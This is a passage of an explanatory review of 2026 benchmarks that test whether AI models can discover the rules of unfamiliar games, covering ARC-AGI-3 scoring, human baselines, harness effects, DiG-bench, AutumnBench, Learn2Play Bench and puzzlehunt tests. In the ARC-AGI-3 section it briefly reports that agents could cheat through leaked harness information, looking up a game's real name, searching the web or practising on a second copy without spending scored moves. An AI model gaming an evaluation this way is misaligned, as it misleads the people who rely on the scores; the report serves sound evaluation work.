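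The formula and ARC Prize's own explanation give different maximum scores for fast play. If the agent needs only 16 actions on the 20-action level, the ratio is 1.25. The printed formula caps this at 1.15 and then squares it, which gives 132%. But the text of the same report puts the maximum at 115%, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* squares the ratio before capping it, which gives 115%. The difference affects only how far a fast level can make up for a slow one.

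Under either reading, the score gives almost no extra credit for a clever shortcut. An agent that finishes the 20-action level in two moves gets 115%, the same as one that takes the intended route in 18. ARC Prize chose this so that one exploit could not dominate a game's score. As a result, RHAE doesn't show whether an agent ever solved a level in a way its designer had not thought of.

### The people behind the baseline

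ARC Prize tested members of the public in person at a centre in San Francisco, three days a week. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved, and played about nine games on average. Each person had one attempt at a game and could restart the current level but not return to an earlier one. Staff asked them to wrap up a game after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. Participants received the same short prompt as the models, and nobody told them the test was related to AI.

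In the report, 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. A game qualified only if at least two people solved all of it at first sight, and the studio reworked or dropped the rest. ARC Prize bases its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games on this rule, which doesn't mean that any one person can solve them all. In the data for the 25 public games, people solved the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who played r11l solved it, but only two of 14 solved bp35.

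The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so the baseline for a late level comes only from players good enough to reach it. For the ninth and last level of bp35, that is two people. ARC Prize excluded participants who raced through games without trying, and any attempt of 30 actions or fewer.

An average person therefore scores well below 100%. OpenAI estimated from the public gameplay logs that the average tester would have scored 48%. At launch, ARC Prize used a stricter baseline, the second-best player. It switched to the median after finding a level in which an unlucky early choice made it impossible to match the best players.

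### From under 1% to 100%

At the launch in March 2026, every model scored below 1% on the semi-private games. The Decoder reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%. After the change of baseline, ARC Prize's April report put Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. If every game had six levels, a score of 0.50% would equal completing the tutorial level at human speed in about six of the 55 games and completing no other levels.

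The next models did no better. ARC Prize read 160 recorded games for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, in which GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. According to a summary of that analysis by Sergey Rodionov, a researcher who builds agents for the games, the models often noticed what a single action did but failed to combine such observations into a correct rule. They sometimes applied ideas from a familiar game that didn't fit, or completed a level without learning anything they could use in the next.

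Scores then rose quickly. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. On 3 September, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on a second one, the provider adapter. Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels.

In November 2026, ARC Prize listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% (on the 9th), Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% (on the 10th) and GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% (on the 17th). With the standard harness, Fable 5.2 ranks above GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) and gives 79% for Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

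| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Games | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | standard | semi-private | 0.50 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | standard | semi-private | 7.8 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | standard | semi-private | 30.2 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | standard | public | 13.3 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's settings | public | 38.3 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | standard | semi-private | 62.7 |
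| September | GPT-6 Astra | provider adapter | semi-private | 99.9 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | standard | semi-private | 79 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | provider adapter | semi-private | 97.72 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | standard | semi-private | 70.3 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | provider adapter | semi-private | 100 |

Smaller models still score near the bottom. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October, and Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 2.55% in November. Yet Inkling solved 81.7% of ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, where the player infers a rule from a few worked examples without having to act. Skill at inferring a rule from supplied examples evidently does not carry over to collecting the examples oneself.

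The competition shows how well a modest system can perform with special preparation. Entrants had to run their agents without internet access on limited hardware and publish their code. ARC Prize scheduled the results announcement for 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, ahead of a competitor called Fields Model.

Another entry, described by Frieder (2026) in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It ran a compressed version of an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on a single graphics card for nine hours. The agents tested their guesses with short batches of moves. They saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files so they could still use them after the model's working memory filled up. One of Frieder's submissions also used model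 weights trained by reinforcement learning on the agents' earlier runs, though never on the test games.

### Remembering the game

The two harnesses differ mainly in what they keep from one move to the next. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. The provider adapter also keeps the model's reasoning, in a form outsiders cannot read, and replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary, a step called compaction.

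OpenAI had traced GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results to this difference. Without its earlier reasoning, the model had to work out the game again at every move from a list of past moves and brief notes. The official harness also limited that history to 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so the history held at most about 42 frames, while the public games take people several hundred moves. An agent could therefore lose the record of an experiment when it still needed the rule it had learned from it.

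Reasoning effort matters much less when a model has better memory. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With the provider adapter, which improves memory, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every effort level from medium up. Higher effort helps a model that has to rebuild its understanding of the game at each move, but seems to add little otherwise. Astra's best run also cost less with the adapter, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 without it.

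### Programs as world models

Some researchers have the agent write its world model as a program. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an early version. A coding agent maintains a Python program that imitates the game, checks it against everything seen so far, simplifies it, and uses it to plan before making a move. The agent scored 63.8 on the public games with GPT-5.5.

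Skoutnev and colleagues made the checking compulsory in their system, Twin. The agent revises a program with two parts: one predicts the next frame from a frame and an action, and the other determines from a frame whether the level is won. When a game starts, the first part returns the frame unchanged. In ft09, this prediction fails at the first click that recolours a tile. The harness then shows the agent which cells the program got wrong, and the agent rewrites it. The harness blocks further moves until the program reproduces every recorded move, cell by cell.

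Once the program passes, the harness uses it to search for the shortest sequence of moves that wins the level. It then plays that sequence in the real game one move at a time and stops when a frame differs from the prediction, so a failed prediction uses up one move and reveals a specific error.

The goal is harder to work out than the rules, because the agent can learn something about the rules from every move but sees what winning looks like only when it completes a level. The harness therefore searches the program for reachable frames that look like progress, such as one in which a colour has disappeared, and the agent turns the most promising one into a tentative definition of winning. If a frame it has already seen fits that definition, the harness rejects the definition without using a move, because the level didn't end there.

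With GPT-5.6 Sol, Twin scored 93.3 on the public games and completed 179 of the 183 levels. The same coding agent without the Twin harness scored 61.1 and completed 148. The paper also compares Twin with the bare model's score of 7.8, but that score comes from the semi-private games. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 with the standard harness.

The program predicted the whole next frame correctly on 79% of moves it had never seen in that situation, which it could not have done by storing past moves. The first definition of winning that the agent committed to was right on 156 of the 179 completed levels. These results are good evidence that the system discovers rules, and people can read the code to see which rules it found.

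Twin did worst on sc25, where a hidden countdown runs on the fourth level. Its program reads one frame at a time, so it cannot represent a countdown that no frame shows, and the agent spent 647 of its 701 actions on that level. The plain coding agent did better there by trial and error, scoring 44.8 against Twin's 32.7. Ten of the 15 people who tried sc25 finished it.

Schema, a similar system, scored 98.98 on the public games, but it used the better of two models for each game. In *Tycho* (2026), by Jens Lehmann, the playing agent can ask a second agent to build the program when it judges this worthwhile. Claude Opus 5 completed all 183 public levels this way in 6,641 actions, 61% fewer than the human baseline.

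It is less clear that the program itself produces these scores. Rodionov tested this in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) by running four versions of one agent on the 25 public games. All four could write and run code. One was required to keep only a written description of the game. The other three also had to maintain a program, with or without regular prompts to simplify it and tools to check it against past moves.

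| Model and reasoning effort | Written notes | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The fully checked program always scored highest, but its lead over written notes ranged from 2 to 13 points. Each version played each game only once, so small differences in the table mean little. Changing the model and the effort setting raised the notes-only agent's score from 34.2 to 72.5. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, that agent completed every public level in 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Stronger models apparently need less help keeping their account of a game in order.

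GPT-6 Astra appears to do much of this work unprompted. ARC Prize observed that it turned game mechanics into logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the state of a game and planning moves. ARC Prize had predicted in the April report that the best ideas from outside harnesses would end up in the models.

High scores on the public games should count for less than the official results. Anyone can study those games, so ARC Prize keeps scores on them off its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a harness that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human games. Skoutnev and colleagues note that GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ends in February 2026, a month before ARC-AGI-3 launched, but ARC Prize had already published three preview games in July 2025. Agents may also cheat. Rodionov's early harnesses leaked information that let an agent find out a game's real name,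 search the web, or open a second copy of the game to practise without using up scored moves. Rodionov closed these gaps and used none of the affected results in this comparison.

### Does the score belong to the model?

OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the new model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. Press coverage compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. The technology site TNW, which had also published the comparison, later objected to it in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

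TNW's best argument is that Astra scored 96.7% in the provider adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than on the standard harness at maximum effort. TNW argues that if the software around the model matters this much, the credit belongs to the software.

ARC Prize had taken a similar position in April, when it announced that its official leaderboard would not use harnesses. It had asked researchers to build harnesses with access to only three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35. The foundation concluded that such harnesses contain their designers' ideas about the games and help only in games where those ideas apply. It compared the score it wanted to that of a person who walks into the testing centre unprepared.

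OpenAI replies that a test always measures a model together with its settings, and that it trains and sells its models with memory switched on. The analogy with the person in the testing centre supports OpenAI here, because nobody erased the participants' thoughts after every click. The provider adapter gives the model no hints about the games or strategy for playing them, so the April objection to hand-built harnesses doesn't apply to it. The objection does apply to Frieder's competition entry and, to a lesser degree, to Twin, whose creators required the agent to write and test a program before moving.

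The adapter can't be the whole explanation either. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features, retained reasoning and compaction, and scored 38.3% on the easier public games. About five weeks later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the harder ones. The better memory let Astra reach human efficiency, but it wasn't enough for the older model. ARC Prize is right to now report the standard score alongside the adapter score, since the standard score still measures how well a model can play when it has only its own notes to rely on.

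The objection is still partly valid, because each company's adapter is different and outsiders cannot inspect the reasoning it stores. A gap of a point or two between Claude, Gemini and GPT models is therefore hard to interpret. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when The Decoder covered OpenAI's July result, but considered it acceptable if the settings and costs are published.

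### Human efficiency, counted in moves

GPT-6 Astra's result shows that a model can work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game in about as few moves as people who succeed, and usually fewer. Simple recall is an unlikely explanation because the games are semi-private. The result is therefore much better evidence of invention in the strict sense than a success rate on a published puzzle.

However, the score depends only on the number of moves. Twin used 2.6 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) on 25 games, or about 224,000 per move. It took 3.7 hours per game on average, while a person's median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. If ARC Prize's best run with GPT-6 Astra covered each of the 55 semi-private games once, it cost about $340 per game. The people in San Francisco cost less than $20. A player who can try thousands of sequences in simulation before choosing one will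 need few real moves, and no human can do this. Leaving computation out of the score matters little when real moves are expensive or dangerous, but a great deal when computation is the main expense.

Training on similar games could also help a model. ARC Prize believes this happened with its two earlier tests. During a check of ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3 used the test's own code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. A laboratory could likewise generate thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and train on them. This is harder because the private games use different mechanics from the public ones, but outsiders cannot check whether a laboratory has tried it.

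The games also have properties that an agent can rely on without having to learn them through play. Every level has a solution, and at least two people have solved each game in half an hour or less. The rules are built from objects, shapes and simple physics, and the screen shows nearly everything that matters. The only legal moves are a handful of keys and a click.

These guarantees may explain much of the contrast with the results in the previous section. The same GPT-6 Astra completed 23% of the kitchen tasks in RoboQuest and never got through a gate that opened with a switch. The mazes were far simpler than most ARC-AGI-3 games, but the model saw them only as images and could look back at only three frames. Running ARC-AGI-3 with images instead of text and the provider adapter still on would show how much of Astra's ability depends on receiving an exact grid.

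ARC Prize could also separate discovering a game's rules from playing it well. For some games, it has estimated the fewest moves a player needs once they know the rules. It treats the gap between that number and the best first attempt by a person as the number of moves spent exploring. Telling GPT-6 Astra the rules and counting its moves again would allow the same comparison for the model. Without this control, an agent that beats the median person may have planned its route better without learning the rules any faster.

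The next test in the series is supposed to drop these guarantees. Nicky Case and Nora Danger, who built a reasoning program without neural networks, describe ARC-AGI-4 as a test of "open-ended innovation" in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026). RHAE could not score such a test, because it requires a level that ends and a count of the moves people took to finish it, and a search for something new has neither.

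## DiG-bench and AutumnBench, tests of learning by experiment

To do well on ARC-AGI-3, a player has to find the rules of a game, keep track of a large grid and plan an efficient route, and a low score doesn't show which of these went wrong. Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues tried to isolate rule-finding in *DiG-bench* (August 2026), a benchmark of 70 handmade games that each fit on a line or two of text. They also tested players who were given the rules, a control that ARC-AGI-3 lacks.

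Each game shows a short string of letters, numbers and symbols. The player answers with a single character, usually chosen from fewer than ten, and the string changes. The player isn't told what the characters do or what completes a level. A game has between one and 16 levels, each with a limited number of steps, and a player who runs out of steps loses a life.

The hidden rules vary a lot. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Another builds on the logic puzzle about knights who tell the truth and knaves who lie, but the knaves become truthful when the knights outnumber them. A player who assumes the usual rules will get this wrong.

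Many of the games have a creative mode, a sandbox that the player enters and leaves by typing a slash. Steps in the sandbox don't count towards the level's limit. The sandbox usually starts from a different position than the level does, so the player can use it to learn how things work but not to rehearse a solution.

### The tripling tile

In the game P-21, the player learns on the second level that typing a full stop while holding the letter n builds a bridge. The third level has a barrier three characters wide, vvv, and the bridge is too short to cross it. The player switches to creative mode, experiments, and finds that the bridge is three times as long if they stand on a tilde (~) while building it.

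Back in the level, the player has already made moves that rule out a win, so they let the remaining steps run out, which costs a life and restarts the level. This time they carry the tilde to the barrier, stand on it, build the long bridge and walk across to the goal.

The useful experiment here brought the player no closer to the goal at the time. Battleday and colleagues wanted to see experiments like this, so they don't score efficiency, whereas ARC-AGI-3 penalizes every exploratory move. A player can explore as much as the step limits allow.

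### Told the rules, a model won almost every game

Battleday and colleagues tested eight models in a basic harness, a simple loop that also returns each model's earlier reasoning to it where the provider allows. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, won 50 of the 70 games. The weakest, the small open model Qwen 3.6 27B, won one. Together, the eight models won 57 different games, but only 9 of the 20 in the two hardest of the seven tiers. For each of the 70 games, at least one person won on their first attempt.

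In the rules-given control, the researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of how each game works and what wins a level, but no strategy advice. It won 69 games, compared with 18 when it had to find the rules itself. In the one game it still lost, it completed seven of the eight levels instead of two. It also almost stopped using creative mode, presumably because it had little left to discover. The researchers counted a game as won if any Gemini run won it, but that can't explain a gap of 51 games.

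So Gemini 3.1 Pro could already plan and carry out solutions to nearly all the games, but it lacked the rules. In EmbodiedLab, the simulated school laboratory, telling models the procedure and formulas changed nothing, because they still had to handle the apparatus. The description in the DiG-bench control covered both the rules and the winning condition, so the control doesn't show which was harder to find. Battleday and colleagues also ran it on only one model.

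They suspected that ARC-AGI-3 is hard partly because of its grids, so they rewrote five of its public games as short strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored below 1% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games, completed every level of all five. It averaged 29 steps per level (median 24), and people averaged 47 (median 23). But some of the original puzzles depend on spatial layout, which is lost in a string, so the rewritten games may have been easier. The harness also differed, since ARC Prize's standard harness discards the model's earlier reasoning. The result fits the view that Gemini's trouble with ARC-AGI-3 was not only in finding rules, but it doesn't separate the effect of the grid from the effect of the harness.

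### How hard the hardest games are

Battleday and colleagues sorted the games into tiers by how hard they were for machines, so low scores in the top tier partly result from the sorting. Most models played each game only once, so a game that several models lost through bad luck could end up in too high a tier, and better luck in a later run would then look like progress. They also counted a run as a loss if it reached its limit, usually $200 or 12 hours. Five of Claude Fable 5's runs on the 20 hardest games ended this way.

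The human record is equally hard to interpret. Battleday and colleagues found their players through personal contacts, academics and puzzle-solving communities. These people tended to enjoy puzzles, and some played a single game for more than an hour without a break. The researchers used the plays only to confirm that each game was solvable, and they don't report how often people failed. "Humans won all 70" therefore means that at least one of these enthusiasts won each game. A typical person might win far fewer than Opus 5 did.

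### Better harnesses after all

Battleday and colleagues also tried models in agentic harnesses, which let a model write code and keep files while it plays. Wherever they could compare the same model in both kinds of harness, it did no better in the agentic one. That was true of Opus 5 in Prime Agent, a system that had reached 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. They concluded that existing harnesses add little to a model's ability to discover rules.

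However, the comparison covered only the 20 hardest games. According to a table in *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two of the three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3, had won none of these games in the basic harness. For those two, the experiment shows only that the extra tools didn't turn total failure into success.

Zeng and colleagues then tested Schema, their own harness, in September 2026 and got a very different result. Like Twin, Schema has the model write its account of the game as a program and checks the program against past moves. GPT-6 Astra played the 21 public DiG-bench games three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the average number of games it won.

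| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Basic harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 8.7 | 19.3 |
| High | 15.0 | 19.7 |
| Maximum | 18.0 | 20.3 |

In its best run, Schema won all 21. In the hardest tier, it won 17 of 27 attempts, while the basic harness won 5. Schema also cost slightly less per completed level, $3.40 compared with $4.00 for the basic harness.

Contamination is an unlikely explanation, because GPT-6 Astra's training data ends in April 2026, four months before DiG-bench appeared. But the developers of Schema could study the public games, and they didn't test their system on the 49 private ones. With that reservation, the finding that harnesses don't help no longer holds in general. Harnesses helped GPT-6 Astra most at its lowest effort setting. At maximum effort, the model won 18 of the 21 games without a harness.

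### Choosing an informative question

One of the public games, P-3, shows the difference between a good experiment and a wasted one. The game has a hidden rule for strings of the letters a, b, c and d. The player may submit practice strings and learns whether each one satisfies the rule. Then comes a quiz of eight new strings, and the player loses a life for each mistake.

Zeng and colleagues describe how GPT-6 Astra solved the third level in Schema. Its first string, "a", satisfied the rule, so it guessed that valid strings end in a. It then tried "b", "c", "d", "ab" and "ba". All five were invalid, and "ba" ruled out the guess. Astra next guessed that valid strings start and end in a, and tried "aa", "aba" and "ac". All three were valid, but "ac" ruled out the second guess. Its third guess was that a valid string has more a's than b's.

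Nine answers now fit the third guess, but they also fit a different rule, that a valid string starts with a and doesn't end in b. Astra next tried "baa", "abba" and "cad", each valid under only one of the two rules. A string such as "aaa" would have been useless because it is valid under both. All three answers matched the counting rule, and Astra then answered all eight quiz questions correctly.

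The formula H(p) from the lockbox calculation also gives the number of bits a player can expect to learn from a yes-or-no question, if each explanation makes a definite prediction. Here p is the total probability that the player gives to the explanations that predict a "yes". H(p) is zero when every explanation predicts the same answer and reaches its maximum of one bit when the probability is evenly split between "yes" and "no". For choosing between the two rules above, "aaa" provided no information, while "baa" provided one bit if the player thought the rules equally likely. The formula only compares explanations that the player has already thought of, so a player who considers a single rule will expect to learn nothing from any question and has no reason to keep testing.

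Models often stop testing for roughly this reason. *BlackBoxQuery BBQ Bench*, a benchmark described on LessWrong, has models identify hidden functions by choosing inputs and seeing the outputs. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.5%, and recent models beat the people who took the test. When models failed, a likely cause was settling on a false hypothesis too early. In the eight-level game P-3, GPT-6 Astra in the basic harness at medium effort never got past level five in three runs, while the Schema run finished the game and lost one life.

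### Asking afterwards what the player learned

A player can win a game with an incomplete or partly wrong account of its rules. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates exploration from testing in its benchmark, AutumnBench. The player first explores a small grid world without any goal or reward and can reset it to its starting state at any time. When ready, the player takes a test that they can pass only if they understood how the world works.

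Suppose, for illustration, that the world is a garden where a click drops water and a seed grows by one cell whenever water touches it. There are three kinds of test:

- In masked-frame prediction, the player sees a recording with some parts covered and chooses which of six pictures shows what is under the cover at the end. In the garden, this could be the height of a plant that got wet twice behind the cover. Guessing succeeds one time in six.
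- In change detection, the player goes on playing in the garden, and at some point a rule changes. Water might stop making the seeds grow. The player has to name the first step at which the change showed. A late answer earns partial credit, and an answer that is too early earns none.
- In planning, the player gets a target picture for part of the grid, such as three plants of equal height, and has to bring it about.

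Players know beforehand which kind of test is coming but not its details. The benchmark has 43 worlds with one problem of each kind per world, for a total of 129 problems. Most worlds are grids of 16 by 16 cells. In 17 of the 43 worlds, the same action can have different results because of chance.

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and removed those who failed attention checks. Each person attempted five problems of one kind, so about 20 people attempted each problem. Five AI models from 2025 attempted each problem once: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. The models received the grid as a text array of colour names and had no time limit, while people watched a display that advanced three to eight times a second.

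People outscored all five models in every world and on every kind of test. PPC Land's *MIT researchers expose major gaps in AI world understanding* put the human score at 0.935 out of 1. For each problem, Warrier and colleagues used the 80th percentile of the 20 participants' scores rather than the average, arguing that many participants had made little effort. On problems marked only right or wrong, such as the planning problems, the human score is therefore perfect if at least five of the 20 people succeed. The comparison shows that some ordinary people understood each world better than the models did, but not how well most people did.

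### Resets as experiments

The exploration records are more informative than the scores. People reset the world at least once in all 43 environments. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset it in 31 of them, and the other four models each had three to eight environments with no reset.

People also used resets differently from the models, tending to repeat much of what they had just done. Warrier and colleagues measured this overlap by the longest series of actions that appears in the same order before and after a reset. The overlap averaged 0.64 for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the models. In the garden, a person might click twice on the left, reset, click once on the left and once on the right, and compare. When only one thing changes between two attempts, the player can tell what caused the difference. An agent that never resets has to work out causes in a world that its earlier actions have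 altered.

Waiting is also an experiment, because it shows the player what the world does by itself. The models rarely waited. In their written reasoning, they treated clicks and key presses as the way to get information and seldom considered resetting or waiting.

In masked-frame prediction, some models also detected that the recording contradicted a rule they had inferred while exploring, but still answered according to that rule. Warrier and colleagues give an example but no count, so the frequency of this error is unknown. They also did not establish that resets cause better learning, which would require an experiment that prevents people from resetting or makes models reset. The models tested date from 2025, before scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 100%.

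### Do newer models still hold on to bad ideas?

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, October 2026) tested much newer models on 20 text games with deliberately odd rules. In one game, an employee gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, not by working hard. Players play each game five or ten times and can use what they learned in earlier rounds. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game through the same interface.

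The table shows normalised scores, averaged over the games. The best score is a player's highest in any round, and the average score covers all rounds. OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex are general-purpose harnesses for coding agents.

| Player | Best score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |
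| Best three students in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Best five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 |

Li and colleagues stress that the top student beat every agent. But they picked that student from more than 20, separately for each game and after seeing the results, and averaged each agent's scores over three trials. GPT-6 Astra and both Opus models had higher best scores than the five strongest students, so these models must have beaten the typical student by a wide margin.

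The students varied their approach more than the agents did. In games that stayed the same from round to round, consecutive rounds by the best three students had an average similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.66 for the agents. After a round that went worse, these students set a new personal best in the next round 33% of the time, while the agents did so 22% of the time. The agents' figures pool all the tested systems, including weak ones, so they may overstate the problem in the strongest models.

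In a game about combining ingredients into gems, one Opus 5 run decided after a few failures that it couldn't make the more valuable gems, and it kept repeating the recipes it knew. Another run used EvoTest, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions between rounds. After a single combination failed, EvoTest added an instruction to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. Once the agent had written down the wrong conclusion, it could no longer see the evidence that might have corrected it.

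Li and colleagues recommend keeping the full record of past rounds for this reason, but their results only partly support the advice. With Kimi K3, an agent that reread its old records did best among the methods they compared for carrying lessons forward. With Opus 5, EvoTest had the highest best score (66.1), and the plain records came third (60.9).

Another experiment changed the characters or objects in every round to test whether agents had learned a game's rule or just its layout. Opus 5 kept improving almost as fast as before, at 3.5 points per round instead of 4.1, while Claude Sonnet 5's rate dropped from 4.9 to 2.2. In a game about pleasing bosses, Opus 5 applied what it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 started testing again with each boss. So at least some 2026 models form general rules and revise them when a prediction fails, which the 2025 models in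 AutumnBench often didn't do. The newer models still tend to stop looking once something works.

Models' difficulty learning from experience may be fading. In July 2026, *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, by the research group Epoch AI, reported little sign that models learned from repeatedly playing the complex board game Earthborne Rangers. A few months later, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* named Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten games.

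Learning from evidence that someone else collected is a separate skill, which Onoda, Kawano and colleagues measured in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (November 2026). They replayed recordings of people playing 20 public ARC-AGI-3 games and had models predict each next frame, so the models chose no moves. They then checked 69 rules, such as a tile that rotates whatever lands on it, and counted how many times a model had to see each rule at work before it predicted the effect. Their own small network, which adjusts its weights after every move, reached 70% accuracy on half the rules within 36 occurrences. Within 100 occurrences, Qwen3.8-Flash, which had to learn from the text of the recording alone, reached that accuracy on less than half as many rules as the small network did. The small network had trained on other ARC-AGI-3 games, and Qwen3.8-Flash is far from the strongest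 language model, so the result doesn't show how GPT-6 Astra would do.

### People learning games in a brain scanner

Comparing scores doesn't show whether people and models learn in the same way. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, May 2026) used brain scans of 32 people taken while they learned simple grid games. The players saw unlabelled coloured shapes and had to work out what each one did. Each person played six games of nine levels, spending a minute on each level.

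Eight open-weight models from the Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek families then played the same games in text form, with objects given only as colours and positions. But the prompt added some general hints about grid games and how to look for rules. Botos and colleagues counted the steps each player took to win a level for the first time and measured how far the distribution of these counts was from the human one. A distance of zero means the two are identical. DeepSeek V4-Pro came closest to people, at 0.28. A program that starts with a built-in vocabulary of possible game rules and weighs them by Bayesian updating was at 0.49. Two conventional game-learning networks, which have to adjust their weights through long practice, were at 3.07 and 3.22.

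This similarity in speed applies only to levels that the player won. People solved 75% of their levels, the best model, DeepSeek V3.2, solved 65%, and the smallest Qwen model solved 11%. When people won a level again, they needed a median of 32 steps, while the models needed between 45 and 88. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, detours included, even after describing a shorter one in their written reasoning. The larger Qwen models did this less, and the DeepSeek models hardly at all.

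Botos and colleagues fed the models what each person had seen, moment by moment, and recorded the activity inside each model before it produced any output. They then tested how well this activity predicted the blood-flow signal in the person's brain. The language models predicted it far better than the game-learning networks did. In the visual areas, correlations reached 0.07 to 0.10 for the strongest language models and stayed below 0.015 for the networks.

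Even a correlation of 0.10 accounts for only 1% of the variation in the brain signal. Brain signals are noisy, and because no two people played the same game in the same way, the researchers couldn't work out how much of the variation any model could predict. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B predicted the brain signals best, but it was not the model that played most like people.

More importantly for rule discovery, the models in this part of the study only watched someone else's game, without planning or acting. The predictions were almost as good when the models received only a tenth of the game's history. The match therefore reflects how a model represents the current screen. Because that representation barely depends on earlier events, it can't be evidence that the model learned the game's rules.

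## Puzzlehunts and picture riddles, and the problem of recall

In the games described so far, a player who is stuck can make another move and watch what happens. Puzzlehunt teams instead get sheets of clues, pictures and numbers, often with no clear instructions. Each sheet leads to a single word or phrase, and the team has to work out what kind of puzzle the sheet contains from the page alone. This makes the sheets a good test of rule discovery, but organisers publish them online with the solutions, so a model may have trained on both.

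### Half a scam

*PUZZLEWORLD* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) includes 667 puzzles from Puzzled Pint, a monthly event that releases its puzzles under an open licence. In one of them, *Just Add Half a Scam* (Chelikani, 2019), the solver plays an art thief and must work out an eight-letter answer from eight situations, numbered from 1.1 to 8.5. Situation 1.1 is about somebody who has starved for days and for whom "everything may not end up fine", and it ends with a 6 in brackets.

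1. Half of SCAM is SC or AM, and the solver adds one of these pairs to the italicised word in each situation. FINE plus AM makes FAMINE, which has six letters and fits the clue.
2. The letters may need rearranging. SPICE, the third answer, has the letters of PIE and SC. The introduction contains two disguised examples, since "ring" stands close to "arming" and "ream" close to "scream".
3. The digit after the point picks a letter. Situation 1.1 gives the first letter of FAMINE, 2.9 the ninth of CONTAINMENT and 3.5 the fifth of SPICE. The eight letters spell FEEDBACK.

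The title reveals the first step, but no instruction covers the third, which requires the solver to ask why anyone would number a situation 2.9.

OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) worked out the words from an image of the sheet. It then looked for a message in the added pairs, which it listed as SC, SC, SC, although FAMINE needs AM. It answered PROTEGE, which has seven letters. o3 solved the puzzle when the researchers typed out the text.

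To give credit for partial progress, Li and colleagues had students write out each solution as a series of steps, 5.4 on average. GPT-4o then checks which of these steps an attempt contains. The step score is the position of the last step reached divided by the number of steps, so an attempt that reaches the second of seven steps scores 2/7. A correct final answer earns full marks.

| Solver | Year | Puzzles solved (%) | Step score (%) |
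|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 18.0 | 40.0 |
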